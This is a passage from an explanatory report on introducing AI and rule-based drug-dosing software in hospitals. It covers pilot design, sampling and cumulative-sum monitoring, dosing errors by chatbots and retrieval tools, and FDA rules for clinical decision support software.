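| 1 | 75 | 4% |

The right value of ρ depends on the fault. A mistyped glucose reading may affect only one dose, so ρ is near 0. For a wrong weight or undetected kidney failure, ρ is near 1. Patients aren't fully independent either, because everyone on a ward may share a faulty glucose meter, and a software update that misreads a unit would affect all of them at once. For faults of that kind, a pilot in ten hospitals reveals more than a pilot with the same number of patients in one hospital.

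### Tacrolimus after a liver transplant

Similar limits apply to a pilot with a very different drug. Tacrolimus stops the immune system from rejecting a transplanted organ. Too little risks rejection, and too much can damage the kidneys and nerves. After a liver transplant, doctors usually aim for a blood level of 8 to 10 ng/mL just before the next dose. Khong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Tacrolimus dosing in liver transplant recipients using phenotypic personalized medicine*, randomised 62 adults at one transplant centre to ordinary dosing by clinicians or to dosing by a formula:

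next dose = current dose × target level ÷ measured level

If a patient on 3 mg has a level of 6 and the target is 9, the next dose is 4.5 mg. A nurse could do this calculation on paper, but *From prediction to practice*, a June 2026 review of AI in liver transplantation, presents the trial as an example of AI dosing.

The researchers analysed 56 patients. In the formula group, levels missed the target range by more than 2 ng/mL on 24.2% of days, compared with 38.4% under ordinary dosing (a difference of 14.2 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 26.7). The share of days with any deviation did not differ significantly. Most of the improvement came from less underdosing, which suggests that clinicians had been cautious about raising the dose. Six patients in each group had an episode of rejection. The clinical team overrode none of the 223 recommendations.

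Before this trial, the team had compared four patients with four others in a pilot, but that pilot tested a different method. The team waited ten days after the operation and fitted a curve to three days of each patient's doses and blood levels. In the trial they wanted to start after three days, when liver and kidney function were changing too fast for the curve, so they switched to the simpler formula. The pilot's promising results therefore provided little evidence about the formula that the larger group received, and that evidence had to come from the randomised comparison itself.

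Khong and colleagues also excluded from the main analysis one patient in the formula group whose blood level the hospital failed to measure on the fifth day. A second analysis of everyone who had received a transplant gave a similar result. Hospitals do miss blood tests, so a pilot should record what the software recommends when that happens.

None of the 27 analysed patients in the formula group had kidney or nerve damage that the researchers attributed to a high tacrolimus level. By an exact statistical calculation, the risk could still have been as high as 10%. Preserving kidney function matters more to patients than the tacrolimus level in their blood. It is the goal of the next study, AIIM, which will test another tacrolimus dosing algorithm, according to *From prediction to practice*.

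### What a 10% sample misses

Once software acts without prior review, hospitals often check only a sample of its decisions, as Utah plans to do with renewals. Take 10,000 unreviewed decisions with a fault rate of 1 in 1,000. About ten are faulty. A random 10% sample contains 1,000 decisions, and the chance that none of them is faulty is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

More than a third of the time, then, the reviewers would find nothing and might conclude that the software had no faults. That assumes they recognise every fault they see; if they recognise only half, the chance of finding nothing rises to 61%. For a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one fault, they would have to check about 3,000 decisions, or 30% of the total.

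A 10% sample of decisions, reviewed afterwards, picks up on average one of the ten faulty ones, and the patient may have taken the drug before the review. Sampling is meant to estimate how often the software errs, and it does that reasonably well for common faults.

Reviewers can find more faults by deliberately choosing some of the decisions they check. Suppose they check the 500 riskiest decisions, such as large dose changes and doses for patients with worsening kidney function, and six of the ten faults are among them. They see all six, then use their remaining time to check 500 decisions drawn at random from the other 9,500, which gives them a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the remaining four. The random sample is still worth keeping because only it can reveal a fault nobody predicted.

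### Criteria set in advance

People who have spent two years on a pilot tend to read an ambiguous result as encouraging. Writing down the criteria for widening or stopping it before it starts makes that harder. Tan, Teo and colleagues (2021) did this in *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)*, for a Singapore pilot of software that adjusts doses of capecitabine, a chemotherapy drug. The software fits a curve to each patient's own doses and tumour markers, which are substances in the blood that roughly track the cancer. They planned to treat ten patients, then decide whether to go on to a randomised trial.

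| Measure | Green: a trial is feasible | Yellow: feasible after changes | Red: not feasible as it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients for whom the software worked | Over 70% | 10–70% | Under 10% |
| Recommendations that arrived in time | 100% | 10–99% | Under 10% |
| Physicians' adherence | Over 70% | 10–70% | Under 10% |
| Clinically significant dose changes | Over 20% | 1–20% | 0% |

The last row is useful, since software that never changes a dose by a meaningful amount isn't worth a trial. But the yellow bands are so wide that the project could continue, after changes, even if nine in ten recommendations arrived late. A sample of ten patients is also too small for a precise estimate. Success in eight of them would count as green, although the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

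None of these criteria concerns harm. Tan and colleagues planned to record side effects but set no level at which they would stop. Instead, they limited the software to recommending 50–100% of the standard dose and required its next recommendation after a severe side effect to be lower. These limits protect against overdose, but an underdose that lets the cancer grow would show up only in the tumour markers or on a scan.

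A hospital that introduces insulin software needs criteria for harm as well. An invented plan for a single ward might look like this.

| Decision | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Widen to three wards | 300 patients treated with no severe hypoglycaemia traced to the software; time in range at most 3 points below usual care; clinicians catch at least 80% of planted errors |
| Pause | One severe hypoglycaemia that the software may have caused; an alarm on the monitoring chart; or more than 5% of doses calculated from a missing or outdated weight |
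| Withdraw | A second such event after a repair; a fault that the developer can't explain within 30 days; or time in range clearly more than 3 points below usual care |

The plan deliberately requires every condition to be met before the pilot widens, but one suspicious event is enough to pause it. An unnecessary pause means some days of dosing by hand, whereas pausing too late could lead to a patient's death. Even after 300 patients without an event, the risk could still be 1%, so the pilot should widen to three wards rather than the whole hospital.

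Pausing the software causes little disruption only if staff can still dose without it. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, which concerns laboratories, recommends starting with human approval of each step, limited permissions and a fallback that staff have already tested. An insulin ward could test its fallback by dosing by hand one day a month. The nurse in charge should be able to pause the software at once, and someone who has no stake in the project should decide when it restarts.

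The plan should also set how often the hospital will compare the pilot's results with usual care. When there is no real difference, a single test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Testing ten times as the data accumulate raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, because each test is another chance for random variation to reach the threshold. Trials with several planned tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each one.

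Evidence from a pilot applies only to the version of the software that was tested. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering new validation after any change to the model, its interface or its permissions. For dosing, the hospital can run 10,000 past cases through the old and new versions and compare the results. A pharmacist can check ten differing doses in about an hour, but if 4,000 differ, the new version should go back to silent running. Little is known about whether hospitals make these comparisons, since *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited direct evidence of how they monitor, adapt and retire such models.

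### A running total of low readings

A cumulative-sum chart is better than week-to-week comparison for detecting a gradual rise in harm, because weekly counts are small and vary by chance. The chart, which factories have used since the 1950s, adds up small excesses over the expected count until the total is convincing evidence of a rise.

In this invented example, 100 patients a week use the software, and about two of them normally have a glucose reading below 3 mmol/L. The hospital wants to know quickly if the number doubles to four. It picks the value halfway between, which is three, and updates a running total each week:

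new total = old total + patients with a low reading − 3, or 0 if the result is negative

An alarm sounds when the total reaches 5.

| Week | Patients with a low reading | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 (alarm) |

The chart responds to the run of high weeks from the fourth onwards. No single week is alarming, because even at the normal rate, five or more patients would have a low reading in about one week in 19.

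A threshold of 5 balances delay against false alarms. If low readings occur independently, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 190 weeks at the normal rate, and detects a doubling of that rate after about five weeks on average. By then about 520 patients will have used the software, and roughly ten more of them than usual will have had a low reading. A threshold of 3 would detect a doubling sooner but give more false alarms, which staff would learn to ignore, as they do needless drug alerts.

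An alarm shows that low readings have become more frequent, but not why. The ward may have taken in frailer patients or started using a new glucose meter. Staff can check these explanations during the pause. The chart can also allow for known differences between patients by comparing each week's number of low readings with the number expected for that week's patients.

The method suits fairly common events. If severe hypoglycaemia affects one patient in 1,000, a ward with 100 patients a week will average one case every ten weeks, and a chart could take years to detect a doubling of that rate. Staff should investigate each case individually and use the chart for milder low readings, which give earlier warning of the same problem. For a slow-acting drug such as levothyroxine, the six-week wait for a blood test would lengthen the time to an alarm from five weeks to about eleven, and a clinic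 should wait at least that long before giving the software more patients.

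## Dosing answers from chatbots and clinical reference tools

Doctors can already ask a chatbot for a dose, even if their hospital is holding back an insulin program until a pilot is finished. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a survey in which physicians' use of AI rose sharply during the year, including for clinical decisions. The maker of OpenEvidence, a US search tool that answers medical questions from published research, claims that almost two-thirds of the country's physicians actively use it. A review titled *OpenEvidence* lists drug dosing among the questions the tool can answer. Doximity, which sells a competing assistant called Doximity Ask, says about 30% of the questions its users type in are about drugs.

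### From a question to a number

A language model that isn't connected to a drug reference predicts a dose the same way it predicts any other text. After the words "the starting dose is", the right number is often the most probable because it was common in the training text. But other numbers also have some probability, and the program usually picks a number with some randomness.

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) gives a rough idea of the odds. The researchers took doses from US drug labels and compared the probability that two small models gave to each true dose with the probability of an altered one. The first model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, favoured the true dose by an average of 2.04 nats, a unit of log-probability, so the typical ratio was

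e^2.04 ≈ 7.7

If the model picked between only those two doses in proportion to their probabilities, at a ratio of 7.7 to 1, it would choose the wrong one about one time in nine. For the second model, Llama 3.1-8B, the difference was 3.35 nats, which corresponds to a wrong choice one time in 30. The leading chatbots are far larger and probably favour the true dose more strongly.

A wrong number from this process rarely looks strange to a doctor, who has seen figures such as "500 mg" on hundreds of prescriptions. The 1,848 items in the same study contain only 449 distinct values, so a dose that is wrong for one drug is often right for another.

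A faulty formula in purpose-built dosing software gives the same wrong dose each time it receives the same inputs, so a tester who finds the fault can reproduce and repair it. A chatbot may answer correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth, or go wrong only when the doctor words the question differently. It also has no compulsory fields, so it can produce a dose without being given the patient's weight, which GlucoTab requires before it can calculate a first insulin dose. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) introduces a test for over-the-counter drugs that checks whether models approve doses that break the dosing rules, and whether they give a definite answer when the question leaves out information they need.

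### What retrieval adds

OpenEvidence and Doximity Ask use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a library of studies, guidelines or drug labels, then gives the model the best-matching passages along with the question. The model can copy a dose from a passage instead of reconstructing it from training, and the reader can follow a citation to the source.

The search often works by turning each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the lists:

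similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for a passage. The top line multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for their lengths. In an invented example where each list has four positions, a doctor asks what dose of a drug to give in kidney failure.

| Text | Drug | Dose | Kidneys | Clearance from the body | Similarity to the question |
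|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| A passage giving the usual dose | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| A passage on clearance that advises halving the amount in kidney failure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The passage with the usual dose ranks higher, although the doctor needs the other one. If the software gives the model only the top result, the answer will give twice the right dose and cite a real source. Real systems use hundreds of positions or more and usually give the model several passages, so this error is less likely but still possible.

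Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* makes the same criticism, that this kind of search finds the most similar text rather than the best current evidence. It cites a study by Javadi and colleagues in which accuracy fell by up to 20% when the retrieved documents contradicted each other. The models blended the conflicting information into one answer without telling the user. The article proposes giving more weight to recent and better-designed studies, which would help with an outdated dose. It also proposes removing passages close in topic but clinically irrelevant, which could screen out a dose meant for a different kind of patient if the software recognised the mismatch.

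Citations to real articles are now common. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references in OpenEvidence's replies to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the answers, and a doctor who confirms only that a cited article exists has learned very little about the dose.

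Doctors also get drug questions wrong when they have the right reference in front of them. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* tested primary care doctors and AMIE, Google's medical conversation system, on 600 questions about drugs. The doctors, who were given the relevant drug labels, answered 67.4% of the easier questions correctly. AMIE, which could search US and British drug references, answered 73.8% correctly, though this was its developer's own test.

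### Mistakes found at Wisconsin

Five researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment and compared its answers with the evidence. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), they found mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose. Asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply.

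The second error is harder to catch. A pharmacist can check a heart drug's dose against a reference in a minute, but somebody has to open a study and see whom the researchers treated to discover that it doesn't apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin's health librarians, points out that earlier research on AI tools had largely overlooked this kind of error. The error explains how Lotan and colleagues could find almost no faults in the references while the Wisconsin team found serious ones in the answers.

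Questions chosen by researchers can show that a tool makes such errors, but not how often doctors encounter them. Jessica Bergsbaken, who teaches at the school and took part in the study, recommends using AI tools together with other resources. That is sound advice for an unfamiliar drug, but following it for every routine question would cancel out most of the time the tools save.

A tool's answers may also change after it has been tested. *OpenEvidence*, another review with the same title, written for Canadian readers, warns that the same question can give different results on different days or from different accounts. When the reviewers repeated a query about cervical screening a month later, the response included ten new references.

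### Doximity's comparison and an independent test

On 29 October 2026, Doximity released research in which its new dose verification tool outperformed general-purpose AI models. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports that the company considers those models rife with errors, and describes the release as its latest attempt to stand out as large AI companies enter health care. Because Doximity sells the tool, the result is a vendor's claim, and its weight depends on who wrote the questions, which reference determined the correct answers, and whether the judges knew which product they were scoring.

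The choice of comparison also matters, because general-purpose models are easier to beat than other clinical products with their own drug references. A hospital considering a tool that verifies doses needs to know how many needless warnings it gives as well as how many errors it finds. If one dose in 200 is wrong, and a tool flags 90% of the wrong doses and 5% of the right ones, only about one in 12 of its warnings will be correct.

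Independent evidence from 2026 covers medical advice in general, not dosing alone. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network built NOHARM, which tests each system on 1,100 real clinical cases and scores the potential harm using about 13,000 physician annotations, according to Fortune (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity bets big on hospital adoption of enterprise AI* reports results for 20 language models and four clinical tools with retrieval. Following a model's advice unchecked could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. The specialised tools did better than the general models, which is consistent with the direction of Doximity's claim but doesn't confirm anything about its doses.

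The ranking is in dispute. Fierce Healthcare puts AMBOSS, another medical reference, first among systems tested through a programming interface and Doximity Ask second, with an error rate of 4.8%. Fortune reports that Doximity Ask came first. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, contests Doximity's score, arguing that a rigorous study would not let an AI with a perfect memory retake the test. He also notes that the study had not been peer reviewed. Nadler has a commercial interest in the ranking, but if a company could adjust its product to the cases between attempts, the second score would be weak evidence of how the product performs on new patients.

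Regardless of the ranking, 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions. A dosing answer might omit a dose reduction for weak kidneys or an instruction to repeat a blood test. The doctors in the Imperial College simulation caught extreme doses by comparing them with their own, but this kind of comparison won't reveal a missing blood test to a doctor who hasn't thought of it herself.

These results have largely replaced older, more alarming ones. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025), seven critical-care pharmacists reviewed complete drug regimens that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-2 and Llama-2-70b had written for seven test cases. The researchers queried the models in autumn 2023, several model generations ago. The pharmacists found a potentially life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% of their reviews of GPT-4 and 57.1% of their reviews of Claude-2.

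Even then, pharmacists disagreed about which regimens were life-threatening. The GPT-4 figure represents eight of 49 reviews, and all eight concerned the same three cases. Those cases received 21 reviews, and in the other 13 the pharmacist did not judge the regimen life-threatening. Neither NOHARM nor the AMIE test used these cases or this measure, so the gap between the old and new figures can't show how much safer the models have become.

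### Showing vetted text

Publishers of drug references prefer to restrict the model to text that experts have checked. In *AI-powered drug dosing requires trust, integration, and innovation* (2026), Wolters Kluwer says its product, UpToDate Expert AI, answers from dosing content that clinicians and pharmacists write and update. In the company's survey, 77% of physicians rated hallucinations, or invented content, as a high-impact risk. Wolters Kluwer sells both the reference and the assistant, and gives no error rate for the combination.

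*How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions* (Mullie, 2026) describes a similar design in more detail. Mullie, who heads clinical AI at Doximity, writes that the model uses a fixed set of lookups and calculators instead of generating doses from memory, and that the system should decline to answer when its search finds no acceptable evidence. He acknowledges that each stage can fail and that current models will inevitably produce some unsupported answers. He also reports a blinded audit of 50 real interactions, in which physicians rated the answers 4.6 out of 5 on average. One dangerous answer with a score of 1 would lower such an average by less than 0.1.

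The strictest approach is to show drug reference entries without any AI-generated text. Doximity says its assistant can do this for more than 3,200 drugs. This prevents invented numbers and misread studies, but the doctor still has to work out her patient's dose from the entry.

Editors also have to decide what the vetted text will say. In *Doximity GPT vs OpenEvidence*, a physician asked two tools about omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, for children with an inflamed oesophagus. OpenEvidence capped the dose at 20 mg twice a day, while Doximity's tool allowed up to 40 mg per dose. The physician thought the lower cap was safe but would probably give bigger children too little. Editors could choose one figure, but every doctor would then see the same answer, including any mistake in it.

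### Checking the number with fixed rules

A second group of developers would have the model handle the language and ordinary software do the arithmetic, and the case for this is strong. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (March 2026) examined a test in which models read a patient's notes and calculate medical scores or dose adjustments. When models answered directly, the best result on a Stanford leaderboard was 34.8%. The paper attributes much of the difficulty to recalling exact formulas and doing long calculations unaided, which a calculator makes unnecessary.

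Kidney function shows what a rule can catch. A standard formula estimates how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine, a waste product, in millilitres a minute:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women

A hypothetical 80-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL has an estimated creatinine clearance of 29.5 mL/min by the Cockcroft-Gault formula. If a drug's label halves the dose below 30 mL/min, a chatbot that recommends the usual dose would give her twice the labelled amount. Her creatinine looks close to normal, so a busy doctor could easily accept the recommendation. A separate program would calculate her clearance and block the answer or show a warning.

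The check works only if it uses the correct patient values. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) notes that models still made frequent errors when told which calculator to use, because they also had to extract the patient's values from the notes. If the model takes a weight of 60 kg from an old note, the clearance comes out at 35 and the dose stays too high. The program should therefore read weight and creatinine directly from the record, although this won't correct errors in the record itself, such as an 80 kg patient recorded as 180 kg.

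Rules also contain mistakes. The March audit found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's official calculators, including wrong coefficients in a formula for kidney function. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* describes how software that builds a dose table from drug labels may record a maintenance dose as a maximum, or an adult dose as a child's. If the table listed an adult maximum for children, checks against it would allow the same overdose every time. But a pharmacist can find and correct that entry once, which is not possible with a number that a model generates anew for each question.

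A dosing rule can also be too simple. *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint on potassium, criticises an existing test of AI agents for using a single dosing rule, even though small errors can cause a fatal heart rhythm. A rule based only on the potassium level in the blood would not account for how well the kidneys remove potassium.

| Error | Vetted text, shown word for word | Separate fixed rule |
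|---|---|---|
| Invented number | Prevents it | Catches it if it falls outside the permitted range |
| Study that doesn't apply | Avoids the model's summary | Catches it only if the dose breaks a rule |
| Missing kidney adjustment | Helps if the reader sees the right paragraph | Catches it if the record has a current creatinine |
| Missing advice to repeat a blood test | Helps if the text includes it | Needs a rule about monitoring as well as dose |
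| Wrong weight in the record | No protection | Little protection without a second source for the weight |

### Introducing a chatbot in stages

The third remedy is to treat a chatbot like any other dosing system. An opinion piece on the physicians' site KevinMD (2026) argues that hospitals should replace doctors' informal use of chatbots with tools that the hospital selects and oversees, so that it can at least see what influences their decisions. The staged methods already described require this, because a hospital can't monitor questions typed into a private account.

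A pilot is harder to design for a chatbot than for insulin software. An insulin program answers one question, how much insulin to give, and a pilot with 300 patients will test it several hundred times. Doctors can ask a chatbot about thousands of drugs in any wording, so a pilot with 300 answers may include only one or none about a particular heart drug for patients with kidney failure.

Silent running can be adapted for chatbots. Hospital pharmacists already answer doctors' dosing questions, so the hospital could send the same questions to the chatbot, hide its replies, and have a second pharmacist compare them with the advice given. It could also repeat a fixed set of 200 questions every week to detect changes in the software. The set would need plenty of patients with weak kidneys, unusual weights or missing information. Even if all 200 answers were right, the error rate on similar questions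 could still be about 1.5%.

The three remedies can work together, and the right mix depends on the question. A doctor who wants the maximum dose on a label needs the label's exact words, because having a model rephrase them adds risk without any benefit. When a dose depends on age, weight and kidney function, a fixed program should calculate it with values from the record, since vetted text alone leaves the calculation to the doctor. Staged testing is most useful for checking what the other two remedies don't control, such as whether the software picks the right passage and whether doctors notice when it doesn't. None of the three protects patients whose doctors find the hospital's tool too slow and ask a general chatbot instead.

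## When dosing software needs a regulator's authorisation

A hospital can choose how to introduce dosing software, but the maker may first need a regulator's permission to sell it. In the United States, whether the maker needs permission depends partly on whether a clinician can check the basis of the advice. In the European Union, software that proposes a dose for an individual patient is generally a medical device, even if a clinician can easily check its advice. Britain's rules are based on an older EU directive and let many makers of advisory software certify it themselves.

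### The US exemption for decision support

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets all four conditions in the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets those conditions.

| Condition | What it means for dosing software |
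|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of measurements | It can use a single glucose result from the record, but not readings from a continuous sensor |
| 2. It displays or analyses medical information | Weight, laboratory results, drug labels and guidelines all qualify |
| 3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations | It can list options, but not issue a specific treatment output or directive, and patients cannot be its users |
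| 4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of its advice, so that they do not rely primarily on it | It must explain its inputs, method and evidence, and the professional must have time to consider them |

Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding, so a maker can defend a different reading of the law, at the risk that the FDA disagrees after the product is on sale. The health secretary can also bring an exempt function back under device regulation, after notice and comment, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

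The line between a single measurement and a pattern is hard to draw for insulin. The FDA accepts software that reads a patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids. It treats hourly heart-rate readings as a pattern, as well as a series of tests over 24 hours for troponin, a marker of heart damage. GlucoTab's users enter glucose four times a day, which falls between these examples. The troponin example suggests that four related readings in a day could count as a pattern, but the FDA describes a continuum and gives no number.

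The FDA relaxed its position on single recommendations in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency's 2022 guidance had drawn criticism. The FDA still says that software with one specific output fails condition 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history, but the example does not mention the dose.

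The FDA published the revision on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January, removing a passage that ruled out urgent decisions under condition 3. The National Law Review suspected that the passage had been left in by mistake. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of webinar slides by two FDA officials, explains that urgency still matters under condition 4. Dosing software for urgent decisions therefore remains a device even if it offers the doctor a list.

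### What counts as independent review

The FDA recommends that the maker meet condition 4 by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how the software works and what evidence supports it. The screen should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data. If an 80 kg patient's weight appears as 180 kg, a warning that it has more than doubled since the last visit would fit this advice.

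Software trained on a large dataset can still be a device if its maker does not explain the basis for its recommendations well enough. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 mammography cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up to a user who has enough time and training to judge the advice. It is still a device because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data or the variables that most influenced each recommendation. Insulin software that displayed only "recommended dose: 44 units" would have the same problem.

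The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions allows independent review. One reason it gives is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It says this tendency is stronger when people must act urgently, because they have less time to consider other information.

However, the condition concerns what the maker intends the software to let doctors do. A product can explain its doses clearly and qualify for the exemption even if busy doctors confirm them without reading the explanation. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests, but it sets no minimum share of wrong doses that users must catch. In the Imperial College simulation, doctors given unsafe advice paid extra attention to the dose but not to the explanations, so a good explanation is weak evidence that anyone will review it.

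### Three products under the test

The four conditions give different results for a simple insulin calculator, a reinforcement-learning system for sepsis, and a chatbot that answers doctors' questions about doses. These results are interpretations of the guidance, not FDA decisions.

| Condition | Weight-based calculator | Intensive-care system | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Meets it | Fails: it uses repeated vital signs | Depends on what the user enters |
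| Medical information only | Meets it | Fails: its inputs include patterns | Depends on its sources |
| Recommendations, not directives | Doubtful if it shows one dose | Fails if it shows one dose | Depends on the question |
| Independent review | Meets it if it shows its working | Fails: the decision is urgent | Hard to meet without stable, checkable sources |

The calculator multiplies 80 kg by 0.4 units per kilogram and shows 32 units. A doctor can check that in seconds, but it is still one specific dose. The enforcement discretion applies only if 32 units is the only appropriate option, and it isn't, because the German guideline's usual range of 0.3 to 0.5 units per kilogram would allow 24 to 40 units. A calculator that displayed this range and let the doctor choose would fit the exemption better. The maker may also be able to rely on a separate FDA policy for simple calculations routinely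 used in clinical practice.

A calculator that qualified for the exemption would still recommend too much insulin for the 80 kg patient whose weight was recorded as 180 kg, even if it clearly showed how it calculated the dose.

The intensive-care system is clearly a device. It would still be one if its maker used only the latest blood pressure and listed three treatments instead of one, because the decision would still be urgent and the software would fail condition 4. In a similar FDA example, software uses symptoms, diagnosis and a blood level of the heart drug digoxin to indicate treatment with an antidote. The FDA calls this software a device because it gives a specific directive for an urgent decision, even though it analyses no streaming signal.

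A chatbot's regulatory status can change from one question to the next. The FDA exempts software that gives health professionals recommendations about a prescription drug, provided that the recommendations are consistent with the drug's current approved label and the professionals can review the basis for them. It advises makers to display the source prominently. A chatbot that retrieves the maximum dose from the label and links to the label could be exempt. If a doctor then pastes in an hour of blood pressure readings and asks for a noradrenaline infusion rate, the chatbot is analysing a pattern and supporting an urgent decision, so it may no longer be exempt.

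The FDA assesses each function of a product separately, which works well for a pump with two menus but poorly for a text box that accepts anything. A maker could limit the questions the software answers or state that it is not for urgent decisions, but that statement would be less convincing if the software still calculated urgent doses when asked.

A chatbot that gives patients doses cannot use this exemption. The guidance's list of devices includes software that helps a person with diabetes calculate mealtime insulin, partly because the user is not a health professional. Some patient software may still benefit from other FDA policies for lower-risk products.

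### Proposals for generative AI

The FDA has begun to consider separate expectations for chatbots and similar systems. On 18 August 2026 it released a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, with comments due by 19 October, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The discussion paper asks 26 questions, including some on monitoring devices after sale and on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

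The paper outlines a way to sort products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a scale of independence from giving information to acting autonomously. A chatbot that quotes a drug label would sit near the bottom of both scales, and one that changed a vasopressor infusion near the top. The paper also suggests stricter controls for tools that patients use, because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise an error.

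The FDA discusses evaluating software before sale through a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how physicians are trained and examined. This suits software that answers many kinds of question, since nobody can test every one. Examiners assume that a doctor who answers 200 varied questions well will handle similar ones sensibly. But a chatbot's answer can change with the wording, so its examiners would need to repeat and reword their questions.

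Some lawyers also doubt whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA traditionally regulates products while states regulate practitioners, but the proposal would have the FDA assess a product somewhat as states assess practitioners.

### Routes to the US market

A maker whose software counts as a medical device usually has three routes to authorisation. The route depends on the software's risk and whether a similar product is already on sale.

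| Route | When it applies | Dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale | The Omnipod 5 insulin system |
| De Novo classification | The product is new but has low to moderate risk | Control-IQ, in 2019 |
| Premarket approval | The product is high-risk, or ordinary controls can't give enough assurance of safety | The MiniMed 670G, in 2016 |

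The De Novo decision on Control-IQ created a category for interoperable insulin controllers and set conditions that later products must meet. Makers of similar controllers can now seek 510(k) clearance by comparing their product with an existing one. This makes authorisation easier as a technology becomes familiar, which supporters of staged autonomy would want. It also means a later controller may reach patients without a large trial of its own.

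The sepsis system has a partial precedent. In 2020 the FDA authorised software from Edwards Lifesciences, through its De Novo route, that suggests when a patient is likely to benefit from intravenous fluid. The category covers software whose advice clinicians use alongside other information, not software that directs treatment independently. A system that also recommended vasopressors would raise new risks, so its maker would probably need a new De Novo classification or premarket approval.

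If testing an unauthorised device on patients poses a significant risk, the sponsor normally needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA and approval from an ethics board. A hospital that wanted doctors to act on the sepsis system's doses in a pilot would probably need both.

### Updating a model within agreed limits

A maker who retrains dosing software may change thousands of recommendations at once. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the product. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission each time.

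The FDA's guidance on AI devices asks for three parts. A plan for hospital insulin software might contain the following invented entries.

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Retrain every six months on records from the same kinds of ward, with no new drugs, patient groups or inputs |
| Protocol for making and testing them | Use 2,000 test cases kept out of training; release the update only if its average error is no higher than the authorised version's, overall and for patients with weak kidneys, and no dose breaks the hard limits |
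| Assessment of their impact | Explain how retraining could cause too much or too little insulin, and how the tests would detect it |

The comparison needs to be with the version that the FDA authorised. If a plan let each update raise doses by up to 5% over the previous version, ten updates could raise them by 63%:

1.05¹⁰ = 1.63

A starting dose of 32 units would rise to 52 after five years, even though no single update looked alarming. A limit on the total change from the authorised version would prevent this.

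Retraining can also repeat the software's own mistakes. If doctors accept 99% of its doses, next year's records will mostly contain doses it chose. The protocol could require an expert panel to set the reference doses for the test cases without seeing the software's recommendations.

These plans are of limited help to someone who wants to withdraw human review in stages, because the updated product must keep its intended use. Moving from doses that a physician confirms to doses that a pump delivers automatically would almost certainly change that use, so the maker would need a new submission with evidence for the automatic version.

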